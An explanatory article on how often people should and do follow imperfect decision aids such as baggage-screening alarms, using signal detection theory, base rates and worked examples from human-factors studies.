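# Optimal and observed compliance with imperfect decision aids

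## What does it mean to comply with an aid that is sometimes wrong?

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a person a warning, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Examples include conflict alerts in air traffic control, programs that mark suspicious spots on a mammogram, and AI advisers that suggest an answer. Almost all are sometimes wrong, so their users need some policy, thought out or not, for when to follow the aid and when to override it. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have compared the policies people follow with the best policies available to them.

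At airports in some countries, software examines the X-ray image of each cabin bag and draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. A screener checks the framed area and either clears the bag or sends it to a colleague, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, had 122 professional screeners do a simulated version of this job. One version of the software resembled equipment then in service. It flagged 86% of the bags that held explosives and 20% of the bags that did not, and about three in ten of its alarms were right. Screeners complied with 28% of those alarms, according to the researchers' summary in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich centre for security research.

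The screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb easy to recognise, even though their 28% compliance rate seemed reasonable because it was close to the share of alarms that were right. The researchers advised airports to have screeners send on every flagged bag whenever fewer than half of the alarms are right, which amounts to 100% compliance. How often should a screener agree with such software, and how often do people in this position agree?

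### Compliance and reliance

In the broad sense, compliance means following the aid's recommendation, whatever it is. The compliance rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the aid's recommendation.

Research on alarms mostly uses "compliance" in a narrower sense, which goes back to Joachim Meyer. His *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting or taking precautions while it is silent. A driver complies with a collision warning by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by paying less attention to the road because it hasn't sounded. Meyer had tentatively proposed the distinction after an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students in that experiment did a visual detection task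 with a two-state warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

People can comply too little with an aid and also rely on it too much, and a single score for "trust in the software" would hide both errors. The Swiss team saw this in a second experiment, with bombs hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, measured compliance as the share of flagged images to which the screener answered "target present", and reliance as the share of unflagged images to which the screener answered "target absent". When the devices stayed inside packed bags, screeners ignored many of the alarms. They also missed most of the bombs that the software had failed to flag, which the researchers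 attributed to over-reliance.

A count of decisions that match the aid's recommendations includes cases where the user would have made the same decision without it. In the first experiment, screeners complied more often with alarms on complete bombs than with alarms on bare explosives, and CASRA suggests that this was because they could recognise the bombs without help. Many studies of AI advice therefore use the reliance level, which is how often users follow the aid when their own judgment differs from its recommendation. This is different from what Meyer calls reliance, which concerns cases where the alarm is silent.

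### Hits, false alarms and the cutoff

To work out how often a user should comply, one first has to describe how good the aid is, and a single figure for accuracy will not do. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed from the 1940s on, starts from a yes-or-no judgment about a world in one of two states. The "signal" (a bomb, a tumour, an impending collision) is present, or there is only "noise". That gives four possible outcomes. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, specified an aid for a simulated subway checkpoint where 30 bags in every 100 held a forbidden item, and the most reliable version of it would produce these counts:

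| | Forbidden item present (30 bags) | No forbidden item (70 bags) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alarms | 27 hits | 7 false alarms |
| Aid stays silent | 3 misses | 63 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of real signals that the aid reports as signals, here 27 of 30, or 0.90. The false alarm rate is the share of non-signals that it reports as signals, here 7 of 70, or 0.10. People often mistake the false alarm rate for the share of alarms that are false, which can be very different. In this table, that share is 7 of 34, or 0.21.

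The theory explains the four outcomes with a simple model, which Meyer and Kuchar (2020) describe for alarms in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. Each case provides evidence of some strength. Signals tend to provide stronger evidence than noise, but their bell-shaped distributions overlap, so some harmless bags look worse than some dangerous ones. The aid alarms whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed value, called the cutoff or criterion. Lowering the cutoff catches more signals but also flags more noise. As long as the distributions overlap, no cutoff eliminates both kinds of error.

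How well the aid tells signal from noise is a separate matter. It depends on the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. This distance is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". If both distributions are normal and equally wide, it follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For Zhou's aid, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe 5 as nearly perfect. The measure of the cutoff is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is 0 when the cutoff lies midway between the distributions, negative when the aid alarms readily and positive when it alarms sparingly.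 The same formulas apply to a person judging cases without help, so user and aid can be compared on one scale.

The three versions of the software used in the 2020 screening experiment show why it is useful to distinguish these quantities. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the reported hit and false alarm rates; the other figures come from CASRA.

| Simulated software | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners complied with |
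|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to equipment in service | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 30% | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 30% | 32% |

The first two versions are equally good at telling explosives from other things and differ only in the cutoff. The third is much worse at this than the first, but its alarms were right just as often. Compliance varied with the share of alarms that were right and hardly at all with d′, so screeners treated a good detector's alarms and a poor one's in nearly the same way.

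### Base rates and predictive value

The share of alarms that are right is the predictive value of an alarm. In general, predictive value is the probability that the aid is right given the output it has just produced, so an aid with two outputs has two predictive values, one for its alarms and one for its silence. Neither is a property of the aid alone. Both depend on the base rate, the share of all cases in which a signal is present, and Bayes' rule gives the connection:

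predictive value of an alarm = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

Take an aid with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Its d′ is about 2.9, higher than that of any software in the table above. Suppose that signals occur in 1% of cases. Then 10,000 cases contain 100 signals, and the aid flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 cases contain no signal, but the aid flags 5% of these as well, which makes 495. Out of 585 alarms, 90 are right:

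0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

So an alarm from this rather good aid is right about 15% of the time. Nothing is wrong with the aid. There are 99 harmless cases for every dangerous one, and a small fraction of a very large group outnumbers most of a small one. Its silence, meanwhile, is right in 9,405 cases out of 9,415, or 99.9%. With the same aid and other base rates the results look like this:

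| Base rate of signals | Alarm is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.99% |

Most things that people build alarms for are rare, so the lower rows are the usual situation. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that even a car warning system with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because hardly any moment of driving precedes a collision. At airports, CASRA puts the share of X-ray images showing real or simulated explosives at 1–2%. Nearly all of those are simulated, because security staff insert test images and send covert testers through the checkpoint. At that base rate, only 4–8% of the alarms from the first software in the screening experiment would be right. In the laboratory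 30% were right, which implies a base rate near 9%. Experimenters need enough targets to analyse, so alarms in the laboratory tend to be right more often than the same alarms at work, and a compliance rate measured in the laboratory does not carry over unchanged.

A comparison of experiments from two laboratories also shows the effect. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, used an aid with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, and put explosives in 12% of the images. Of the aid's 80 alarms, 48 (60%) were correct. The aid in the 2022 experiment with electronic devices had the same hit rate and a similar false alarm rate of 9%, but only 4.2% of the images contained explosives. By Bayes' rule, about 27% of its alarms were correct.

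Both aids were correct in about nine out of ten images, which shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful an alarm is. In the 2022 experiment, a machine that never alarmed would have been correct in almost 96% of the images. It would have been more accurate than the aid but found no bombs. Hügli and colleagues concluded from their data that d′ and predictive value together describe an aid better than accuracy alone does.

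### When is a compliance rate too high or too low?

The screeners described earlier complied with 28% of alarms when 30% were right. A screener who complied with only the true alarms would have the same compliance rate as one who complied with a random 30% of alarms, but the first would let no flagged explosives through and the second would let through 70% of them. The real screeners did better than chance, complying more often with true alarms than with false ones, but they still let through half of the bare explosives that the software had flagged.

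The right response to an alarm also depends on the consequences of each possible error. An alarm that is right 15% of the time probably justifies opening a bag, which takes a few minutes, but may not justify evacuating a terminal. A user who knows nothing else about the case should either act on every such alarm or ignore them all, and those consequences determine which. A user who can also examine the case should require less evidence of danger before acting after an alarm than after silence, which is called the contingent cutoff strategy.

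A user's optimal policy is to follow or override the aid in whichever way gives the highest expected payoff, given the information the user has. A compliance rate means little unless it is compared with this policy. Under-compliance means following the aid less often than is optimal, and over-compliance means following it more often.

Older work mostly uses the terms misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must do the rest of the work. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give real examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the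 automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" imply a judgment, and writers have often applied them without working out what better use would have been. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set the cutoff without considering the base rate. Suppose a driver switches off a collision warning that is wrong 49 times out of 50. This is disuse in the ordinary sense, but it might also be the driver's best policy if the warnings distract and the driver would have seen most of the hazards anyway. The label means little until someone has calculated whether leaving the warning on would have been better.

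The calculation can also show how the harm from giving an aid the wrong weight depends on the aid's sensitivity relative to the user's. Meyer and Kuchar computed how well a user and an aid would perform together if the user gave the aid too much or too little weight. When the aid is half as sensitive as the user, too little weight barely reduces performance, because the aid had little to add, but too much can make the pair perform worse than the user alone. When the aid is three times as sensitive as the user, too little weight is the greater danger and makes the pair perform worse than the aid alone.

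## How often should a user follow the aid when they know nothing else about the case?

Some users of an aid have no other data to check its alarms against. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the examples of a remote smoke detector and an icing alert in a cockpit. Such a user may know how often the alarms are right and how harmful each kind of error is, but cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. The optimal policy is then to respond to every alarm or to none.

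### The cost threshold

Let p be the predictive value of the alarm. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to ignore a true alarm than to act on it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act on a false alarm than to ignore it. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and ignoring is a mistake with probability p:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

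expected cost of ignoring = p × M

Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 1/2 if the two errors are equally bad, and 1/21, or about 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

An alarm that is right 15% of the time, like the one worked out earlier for a signal that occurs in 1% of cases, is well above the 4.8% threshold. Take 100 such alarms and count each false alarm as a loss of one unit. A user who acts on all of them loses 85 units, while a user who ignores all of them misses 15 signals and loses 300, or 20 per miss. Each additional alarm the user acts on saves 2.15 units on average, so the expected loss falls in a straight line as the response rate rises and is lowest at 100%. A rate in between can't be the best one, because the alarms this user skips are as likely to be true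 as the ones they answer. A user who responded to 15% of the alarms because 15% are right would lose about 268 units, more than three times the minimum.

As alarms become less reliable, the optimal response rate drops from 100% to zero at a single point rather than declining gradually. If the same aid is used where signals occur in 0.1% of cases, its alarms are right about 2% of the time. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the optimal response rate is zero. The switch comes at a base rate of about 0.28%, or one signal in 360 cases.

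The same rule applies when the aid is silent. The user should still act if the probability of a signal exceeds F ÷ (F + M). When half of all cases contain a signal, about 10% of the cases on which this aid is silent contain one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the user should act even when the aid is silent. They should therefore act every time, and the aid is of no use to them. An aid helps a user who knows nothing else only if the threshold lies between the probability of a signal after silence and the probability after an alarm. For this aid and this ratio, the base rate must be between about 0.3% and 32%.

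The relative harm of misses and false alarms is usually harder to establish than the aid's predictive value, but a rough estimate is often enough. CASRA advises sending every flagged bag for a search, even when most alarms are false. That would be wrong if a missed bomb were only as bad as an unnecessary search. But if 30% of alarms are correct, the advice is right as long as a missed bomb is more than 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary search.

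### Probability matching

People often use probability matching instead, following the aid about as often as it is right. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe matching as the extreme case of a general human tendency to spread choices over several options, even when this lowers the total reward.

Suppose an aid chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time, and both errors cost the same. A user who always follows it is right 70% of the time. A user who matches follows it in a random 70% of cases and picks the other answer in the remaining 30%. They are right when they follow correct advice or override wrong advice:

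0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

Matching therefore scores 58%. For any aid that is right more than half the time, the loss from matching is (1 − p) × (2p − 1), where p is now the share of the aid's advice that is right. The loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points when the aid is right 75% of the time and is 8 points when the aid is right 90% of the time. With unequal costs, the loss can be much larger, as the 268 units above show.

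In the classic study of how people respond to unreliable alarms, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding psychomotor task and interrupted it with alarms of three levels of urgency, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rates to the expected share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation that apparently covers the same experiment, Bliss (1993) found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on response rates. The all-or-nothing students made the better choice, at least if missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. According to Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, they ignored alarms that were right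 25% of the time and followed those that were right 75% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley also cite work by Wiegmann from 2002 as evidence that people match when they cannot see the raw data behind an aid's advice.

Manzey and colleagues expected to find the same thing over a wider range of alarms, but mostly didn't. Their 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which about six containers a minute passed a control station. A detector showed a red light if it classified the product as faulty and a green light if it didn't. The students couldn't inspect the containers and had to either send them for rework or let them pass. The detector had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. The researchers varied the proportion of faulty containers across five groups, so that alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Everyone had 100 practice trials with feedback and then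 saw the true counts of hits, misses and false alarms. In the two blocks of 100 trials that followed, each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so the threshold was 50%. The students also earned points for mental arithmetic, and part of their pay depended on their points.

Average compliance can't show what policy people follow, because a group's average can look like matching when nobody in the group is matching. If three people in ten answer every alarm and the other seven answer none, the average response rate is 30%. The group averages did look like matching, at least for alarms that were right half the time or less. With alarms that were right 10% of the time, for example, the average response rate in the second block was about 16%. But 35 of the 56 individuals responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%.

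Of the 21 students whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered nearly every alarm, which was optimal. Of the other 35, whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one. The table covers the students who mixed their responses. Its last two columns are calculated on the assumption that these students picked at random which alarms to answer.

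| Alarms that were right | Response rate that earned most on alarms | Mean response rate of students who mixed | Their expected share of correct decisions | Best achievable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 30% | 0% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | any | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 84% | 64% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | nobody mixed | – | 90% |

Even most of these students did not really match. They responded more often than their alarms were right, though in the 30% group the difference was not statistically significant. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students were reluctant to ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise. That reluctance could justify answering every alarm, as three students did, if they minded missing a faulty container much more than the scoring warranted, but it can't justify answering 47% of alarms, because an intermediate rate is never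 better than both extremes, however much a missed fault matters relative to a needless response.

The green lights in the same experiment were a harder test. In the group whose alarms were right 90% of the time, the hit and false alarm rates imply that about 82% of containers were faulty and only 41% of green lights were right. The best policy was to rework every container, which would have been correct 82% of the time, compared with 76% for following the detector on both colours. By the second block, only two of the ten students in that group were reworking nearly all the green-light containers as well.

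The practice, the feedback and the true counts may partly explain why Bliss's students matched so much more than Manzey's, since an all-or-nothing policy makes sense only to someone who is fairly sure which side of the threshold the alarms are on. Schuler and Yang's results fit this idea. They gave 41 university students 100 trials with a simulated surveillance drone and told them nothing about how reliable its threat detector was. Its alarms were right 70% of the time and its silences 84%. The students had to keep a drifting circle centred on one display, and could switch to another to look for threats in photographs. On average, the share of alarms they followed without looking rose from 29% in the first 25 trials to 54% in the last 25. The average moved towards matching, but by then about three-quarters of the students were following either more than 90% of alarms without looking or fewer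 than 10%, in nearly equal numbers. Students in the low group may have been checking the alarms rather than dismissing them, so the experiment is better evidence of how policies become more extreme with experience than of whether they were optimal.

Being able to check alarms changes behaviour a great deal. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, another 80 students could open the raw data on a container, which showed whether the alarm was right but took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Among students whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, none ignored nearly all the alarms, and most checked almost every one. When alarms were right 10% of the time, checking probably lost students points on average. A check had a one in ten chance of turning a loss of two points into a gain of two, so it was worth 0.4 points on average, while eight seconds of arithmetic were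 worth roughly one point at the pace of the first experiment.

### Considering advice without being able to judge it

So far, overriding the aid has meant choosing the other of two answers. Many aids recommend one solution out of several, and a user who rejects it has to find another. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, analysed this situation with assumed numbers. The aid is right 70% of the time, and the user working alone is right 60% of the time. The user thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them, but can't tell good advice from bad, so the accepted half is also right 70% of the time. Thinking about the advice uses up time, and after rejecting it the user finds the correct answer only 40% of the time. The joint accuracy is

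0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

If the user accepts a share a of the advice, joint accuracy is 0.4 + 0.3a, which is again linear. It exceeds the user's own 60% only when a is above two-thirds, and it reaches its maximum of 70% when the user accepts everything. A user who accepts half the advice is right 55% of the time, which is worse than either the user or the aid alone, so someone who expects to reject half the advice would do better to decide without seeing it.

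The lost time makes the pair less accurate than the unaided user. If the user were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, joint accuracy would be 65%, which is better than the user alone. The pair would still do worse than the aid because the user is assumed to accept correct and wrong advice equally often, so each rejection would replace an answer that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time.

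Lehner and colleagues then supposed that the user can discriminate a little, and accepts 70% of correct advice but only 30% of wrong advice. The pair can now reach the right answer in three ways:

- The user accepts correct advice: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- The user rejects correct advice but finds the answer anyway: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084
- The user rejects wrong advice and finds the answer: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084

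The total is 0.658, or about 66%. A little of the improvement comes from accepting 58% of the advice instead of 50%. Accepting a random 58% would give a joint accuracy of 57%, so the other eight or so points come from discrimination. This user would still do better by accepting everything, which would give 70%. With these numbers, a user has to accept more than 78% of correct advice and reject more than 78% of wrong advice to do better than always following the aid.

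A discerning user can get more out of a worse aid. In another of Lehner and colleagues' examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Their joint accuracy is 68%, well above that of either alone. Lehner and colleagues also considered a user who knows little about the aid but can predict, with 70% accuracy, whether they will solve a problem themselves. This user turns to the aid only when they expect to fail, and joint accuracy is 74%. The difference comes from the assumption that this user loses no time in deciding, so it doesn't show that knowing oneself is worth more than knowing the aid. If rejecting advice also took no time, the user who accepts 70% of correct and 30% of wrong advice would reach 74% too.

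Lehner and colleagues defend the default assumption that users can't tell the aid's correct advice from its wrong advice. Otherwise, they argue, the less accurate problem solver would be outperforming the more accurate one before doing any work on the problem. This argument seems too strong. A user can be less accurate than the aid on average and still recognise a particular kind of case that it gets wrong. The paper itself cites an experiment by Lehner and Zirk (1987) in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked led to much better performance. But it is sensible to expect users who want to use discretion to have a reason to think that they reject wrong advice more often than correct advice.

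They also need to be right in some of the cases where the aid is wrong. Lehner and colleagues tried the opposite assumption, that the aid solves every problem the user can solve and some more, and got a joint accuracy of 67% for the user who accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice. They call the effect small, but they compare this 67%, which leaves out the time lost in considering advice, with a figure that includes that lost time. Without lost time in either case, joint accuracy falls from 74% to 67%. A user who can solve only problems the aid also solves should accept all its advice, however good they are at spotting wrong advice, because they have no correct answer to replace it with.

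## How often should a user follow the aid when they can also judge the case themselves?

Most people who use an aid can also see something of the case themselves. A screener has the X-ray image as well as the red frame, and a radiologist has the mammogram as well as the marks on it. What they see is more convincing in some cases than in others, so they needn't treat all alarms alike, as the user of a remote smoke detector must. The best policy is to follow an alarm unless their own evidence against it is strong enough.

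Robinson and Sorkin answered this question in 1985 in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*. Their paper models the contingent cutoff strategy, in which the user applies a lower cutoff after an alarm than after silence. Bartlett and McCarley call the model the standard account of how people work with an aid that gives yes-or-no judgments. The formulas below follow *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the article *Leaving money on the table* (2025).

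### Deriving the two cutoffs

Suppose that half of all cases contain a signal and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The aid has a d′ of 3 and a cutoff midway between its two distributions, so it is right in 93.3% of cases, whether or not there is a signal. The user has a d′ of 2 and, working alone, would be right in 84.1% of cases. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the user is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong.

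After an alarm, and before looking at the case, the user knows that the probability p of a signal is 0.933. This gives the ideal bias, written β:

β = (1 − p) ÷ p = 0.067 ÷ 0.933 = 0.072

The user should report a signal whenever what they see is more than β times as likely to come from a signal as from noise. When β is 0.072, they should report one even if their evidence is 13 times as likely to come from noise, but not if it is 15 times as likely. When the aid is silent, p is 0.067 and β is about 14, so they should report a signal only if their evidence is more than about 14 times as likely to come from a signal as from noise.

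The next step turns β into a position on the user's scale of evidence. If 0 is the midpoint between the user's two distributions, signals are centred on +1 and noise on −1, because the user's d′ is 2. On this scale the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the strength of the evidence, so the cutoff is

c = ln β ÷ d′ of the user = −2.64 ÷ 2 = −1.32

When the aid is silent, the user's cutoff is +1.32, compared with 0 without the aid. A less sensitive user has to move the cutoffs further because their evidence is less reliable at any given strength. With a d′ of 1, the cutoffs would be ±2.64.

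The same rule is simpler to state in terms of confidence. The user should override an alarm only if their own evidence alone would make them more than 93.3% sure that there was no signal, which is how sure they would be with evidence at exactly −1.32. Whichever of the two, user or aid, has the more convincing evidence should decide. Users can apply this rule only if they know how far to trust their own impressions, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* gives this calibration as the first of two conditions for a human–machine team to outperform both its members.

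The pair's hit rate is a mixture. When there is a signal, the aid usually alarms and the user applies the low cutoff. Sometimes the aid misses the signal and the user applies the high one. Φ is the reverse of z and converts a position on the standard normal curve back to a proportion:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − cutoff after alarm) × aid's hit rate + Φ(d′/2 − cutoff after silence) × (1 − aid's hit rate)

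= Φ(2.32) × 0.933 + Φ(−0.32) × 0.067

= 0.924 + 0.025 = 0.949

The false alarm rate is a mixture of the same kind, except that the user's evidence is now centred on −1 and the aid alarms in only 6.7% of cases:

false alarm rate = Φ(0.32) × 0.067 + Φ(−2.32) × 0.933

= 0.0418 + 0.0095 = 0.051

The aided d′ is then z(0.949) − z(0.051), or about 3.27, and the pair is right in 94.9% of cases. A user who is much less accurate than the aid can therefore still improve on its results, reducing errors from the aid's 67 per 1,000 cases to 51. This is called complementary performance: the person and the aid together do better than either alone.

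### Why the same policy gives a rate of 96.5% and a rate of 83%

If a user first judges 1,000 cases alone, they and the aid agree in 796 and disagree in 204. When they disagree, the aid is right 148 times and the user 56 times. Under the optimal policy, the user overrides the aid in only 35 of the disagreements and follows it in the other 169.

The user's final decision matches the aid's recommendation in 796 + 169 = 965 of the 1,000 cases, a compliance rate of 96.5%. The reliance level is lower, at 169 out of 204, or 83%, because it counts only the disagreements and leaves out the 796 cases where the user's own judgment already agrees with the aid. Someone who ignored this aid altogether would have a reliance level of zero but still a compliance rate of about 80%. A user with a compliance rate of 90% would be following the aid in only about half of the disagreements.

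The compliance rate and the reliance level don't show whether the user overrides the aid in the right cases. Of the 35 overrides under the optimal policy, about 25 correct a mistake by the aid and about 10 introduce a new one. A user who overrode the aid in a random 35 of the 204 disagreements would have the same compliance rate and reliance level, but about 25 of those overrides would introduce a mistake and only 10 would correct one. Together, this user and the aid would be right in 91.8% of cases, fewer than the aid alone.

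### The most that a pair can gain

An aid that only alarms or stays silent throws information away. It gives the same alarm when the evidence barely exceeds its cutoff as when the evidence is overwhelming. If it passed on the strength of its evidence, the user could add the two sources together, giving each a weight in proportion to its sensitivity. That yields the highest d′ a pair with independent errors can reach:

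d′ of the pair = √(d′ of user² + d′ of aid²)

For the user and aid above this is √(4 + 9) = 3.61, or 96.4% correct, so the yes-or-no format lowers their accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Using exactly the right weights matters less. Bartlett and McCarley also describe a user who gives both sources equal weight, which yields a sensitivity equal to the sum of the two sensitivities divided by √2, or 3.54 here. Equal weights reduce accuracy substantially only when the two sensitivities are far apart. If the aid is more than about 2.4 times as sensitive as the user, weighting the two sources equally is worse than using the aid's evidence alone.

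For yes-or-no aids there is no such neat formula, so Meyer and Kuchar computed the maximum numerically. For each combination of sensitivities they tried many cutoffs for the aid, worked out the user's best response to each, and kept the combination that gave the highest d′. They then fitted a curve to the results:

d′ of the pair ≈ √(d′ of user² + d′ of aid² − 0.3 × d′ of user × d′ of aid)

The subtracted term represents what the aid loses by giving only two messages. The curve accounts for 99.7% of the variance in the computed values but can be slightly off in individual cases. For the worked example, it gives 3.35, while the exact value is 3.27 when the aid's cutoff is in the middle.

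The first three rows of the table below are cases that Meyer and Kuchar report, and the last is the worked example. The percentages are calculated for an aid that has its cutoff in the middle and gives a signal in half of the cases.

| User's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best d′ with a yes-or-no aid | Best d′ with shared evidence | Better member alone is right | Pair is right, yes-or-no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
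| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.41 | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.27 | 3.61 | 93.3% | 94.9% |

The gains are small, even though these are the best results anyone could achieve. The largest gain in the table is five percentage points, for two equally good detectors. A user with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 together gain less than one percentage point over the aid alone.

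With a bigger difference, such as when the same user works with the aid that has a d′ of 3, the optimal policy is to override the aid only about twice in 1,000 cases. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use information theory to measure the user's part in the decision. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the user's decision that remains once the aid's output is known. It is 1 if the user's decisions are unrelated to the aid's output and 0 if the user always follows it. Under the optimal policy it is about 0.22 for the user with a d′ of 2 and about 0.02 for the user with a d′ of 1. The second user formally has the final decision but should almost never override the aid, which is a reason to consider automating such decisions outright.

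### Too much weight and too little

These maximum values assume that the user moves the cutoff by the optimal amount. To calculate how much a user loses by giving the aid too much or too little weight, Meyer and Kuchar divided the distance between the user's two cutoffs, measured as a difference in ln β, by the optimal distance. A ratio of 1 is optimal. A user with a ratio of 0 has a single cutoff and ignores the aid, and as the ratio grows, the user comes closer to following the aid every time. The optimal distance depends only on the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate. It is 5.27 in the worked example, and would be the same for a user with poorer eyesight or different payoffs.

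The table gives the share of correct decisions for a user with a d′ of 2 paired with each of three aids. The values come from the formulas above.

| Actual shift ÷ optimal shift | Aid with d′ of 1 | Aid with d′ of 2 | Aid with d′ of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 87.8% | 93.6% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 85.2% | 93.3% |
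| Always follows the aid | 69.1% | 84.1% | 93.3% |

With the weak aid, a user who shifts only half as far as they should loses half a percentage point of accuracy, and one who shifts three times as far as they should does worse than with no aid. With the strong aid, shifting three times as far as they should reduces accuracy by one and a half points, but the user and aid together are still as accurate as the aid alone. A user who shifts only half as far as they should with the strong aid is right in 93.0% of cases, slightly fewer than the aid alone.

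Users who give the aid too little weight abandon their own judgment only when the aid's message is stronger than their own evidence. Those changes are worth making, so the pair can't do worse than the user alone. It can do worse than the aid alone, because the user also overrides the aid on evidence that is too weak. Users who give the aid too much weight override it only on very strong evidence, so the pair can't do worse than the aid alone. It can do worse than the user alone, because the user defers to alarms that their own evidence should have outweighed. When the user and the aid are equally sensitive, any weight between ignoring the aid and always following it makes the pair do better than either alone.

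The more the user and the aid differ in sensitivity, the more harm mistakes do relative to what the pair can gain. If the user's d′ is 1 and the aid's is 3, the best possible policy improves on the aid alone by only 0.03 percentage points, while shifting half as far as is optimal makes the pair almost two points worse than the aid. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should be most careful about users' trust where the sensitivities differ most. In earlier experiments, they found that users mostly erred in the harmful direction, giving too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

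### Payoffs and base rates

When the two errors aren't equally bad, the ideal bias has one more factor. Douer and Meyer write it in terms of all four outcomes. They take the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm and divide it by the difference in value between a hit and a miss. This ratio is the same as F ÷ M, the cost of a false alarm over the cost of a miss, from the analysis of users who know nothing else about the case:

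β = (1 − p) ÷ p × F ÷ M

Here p is still the probability of a signal given the aid's output. Changing the payoffs moves both cutoffs in the same direction by the same amount. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which user and aid both have a d′ of 1, the aid gives alarms somewhat readily, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The user's best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alarm and +0.31 after silence.

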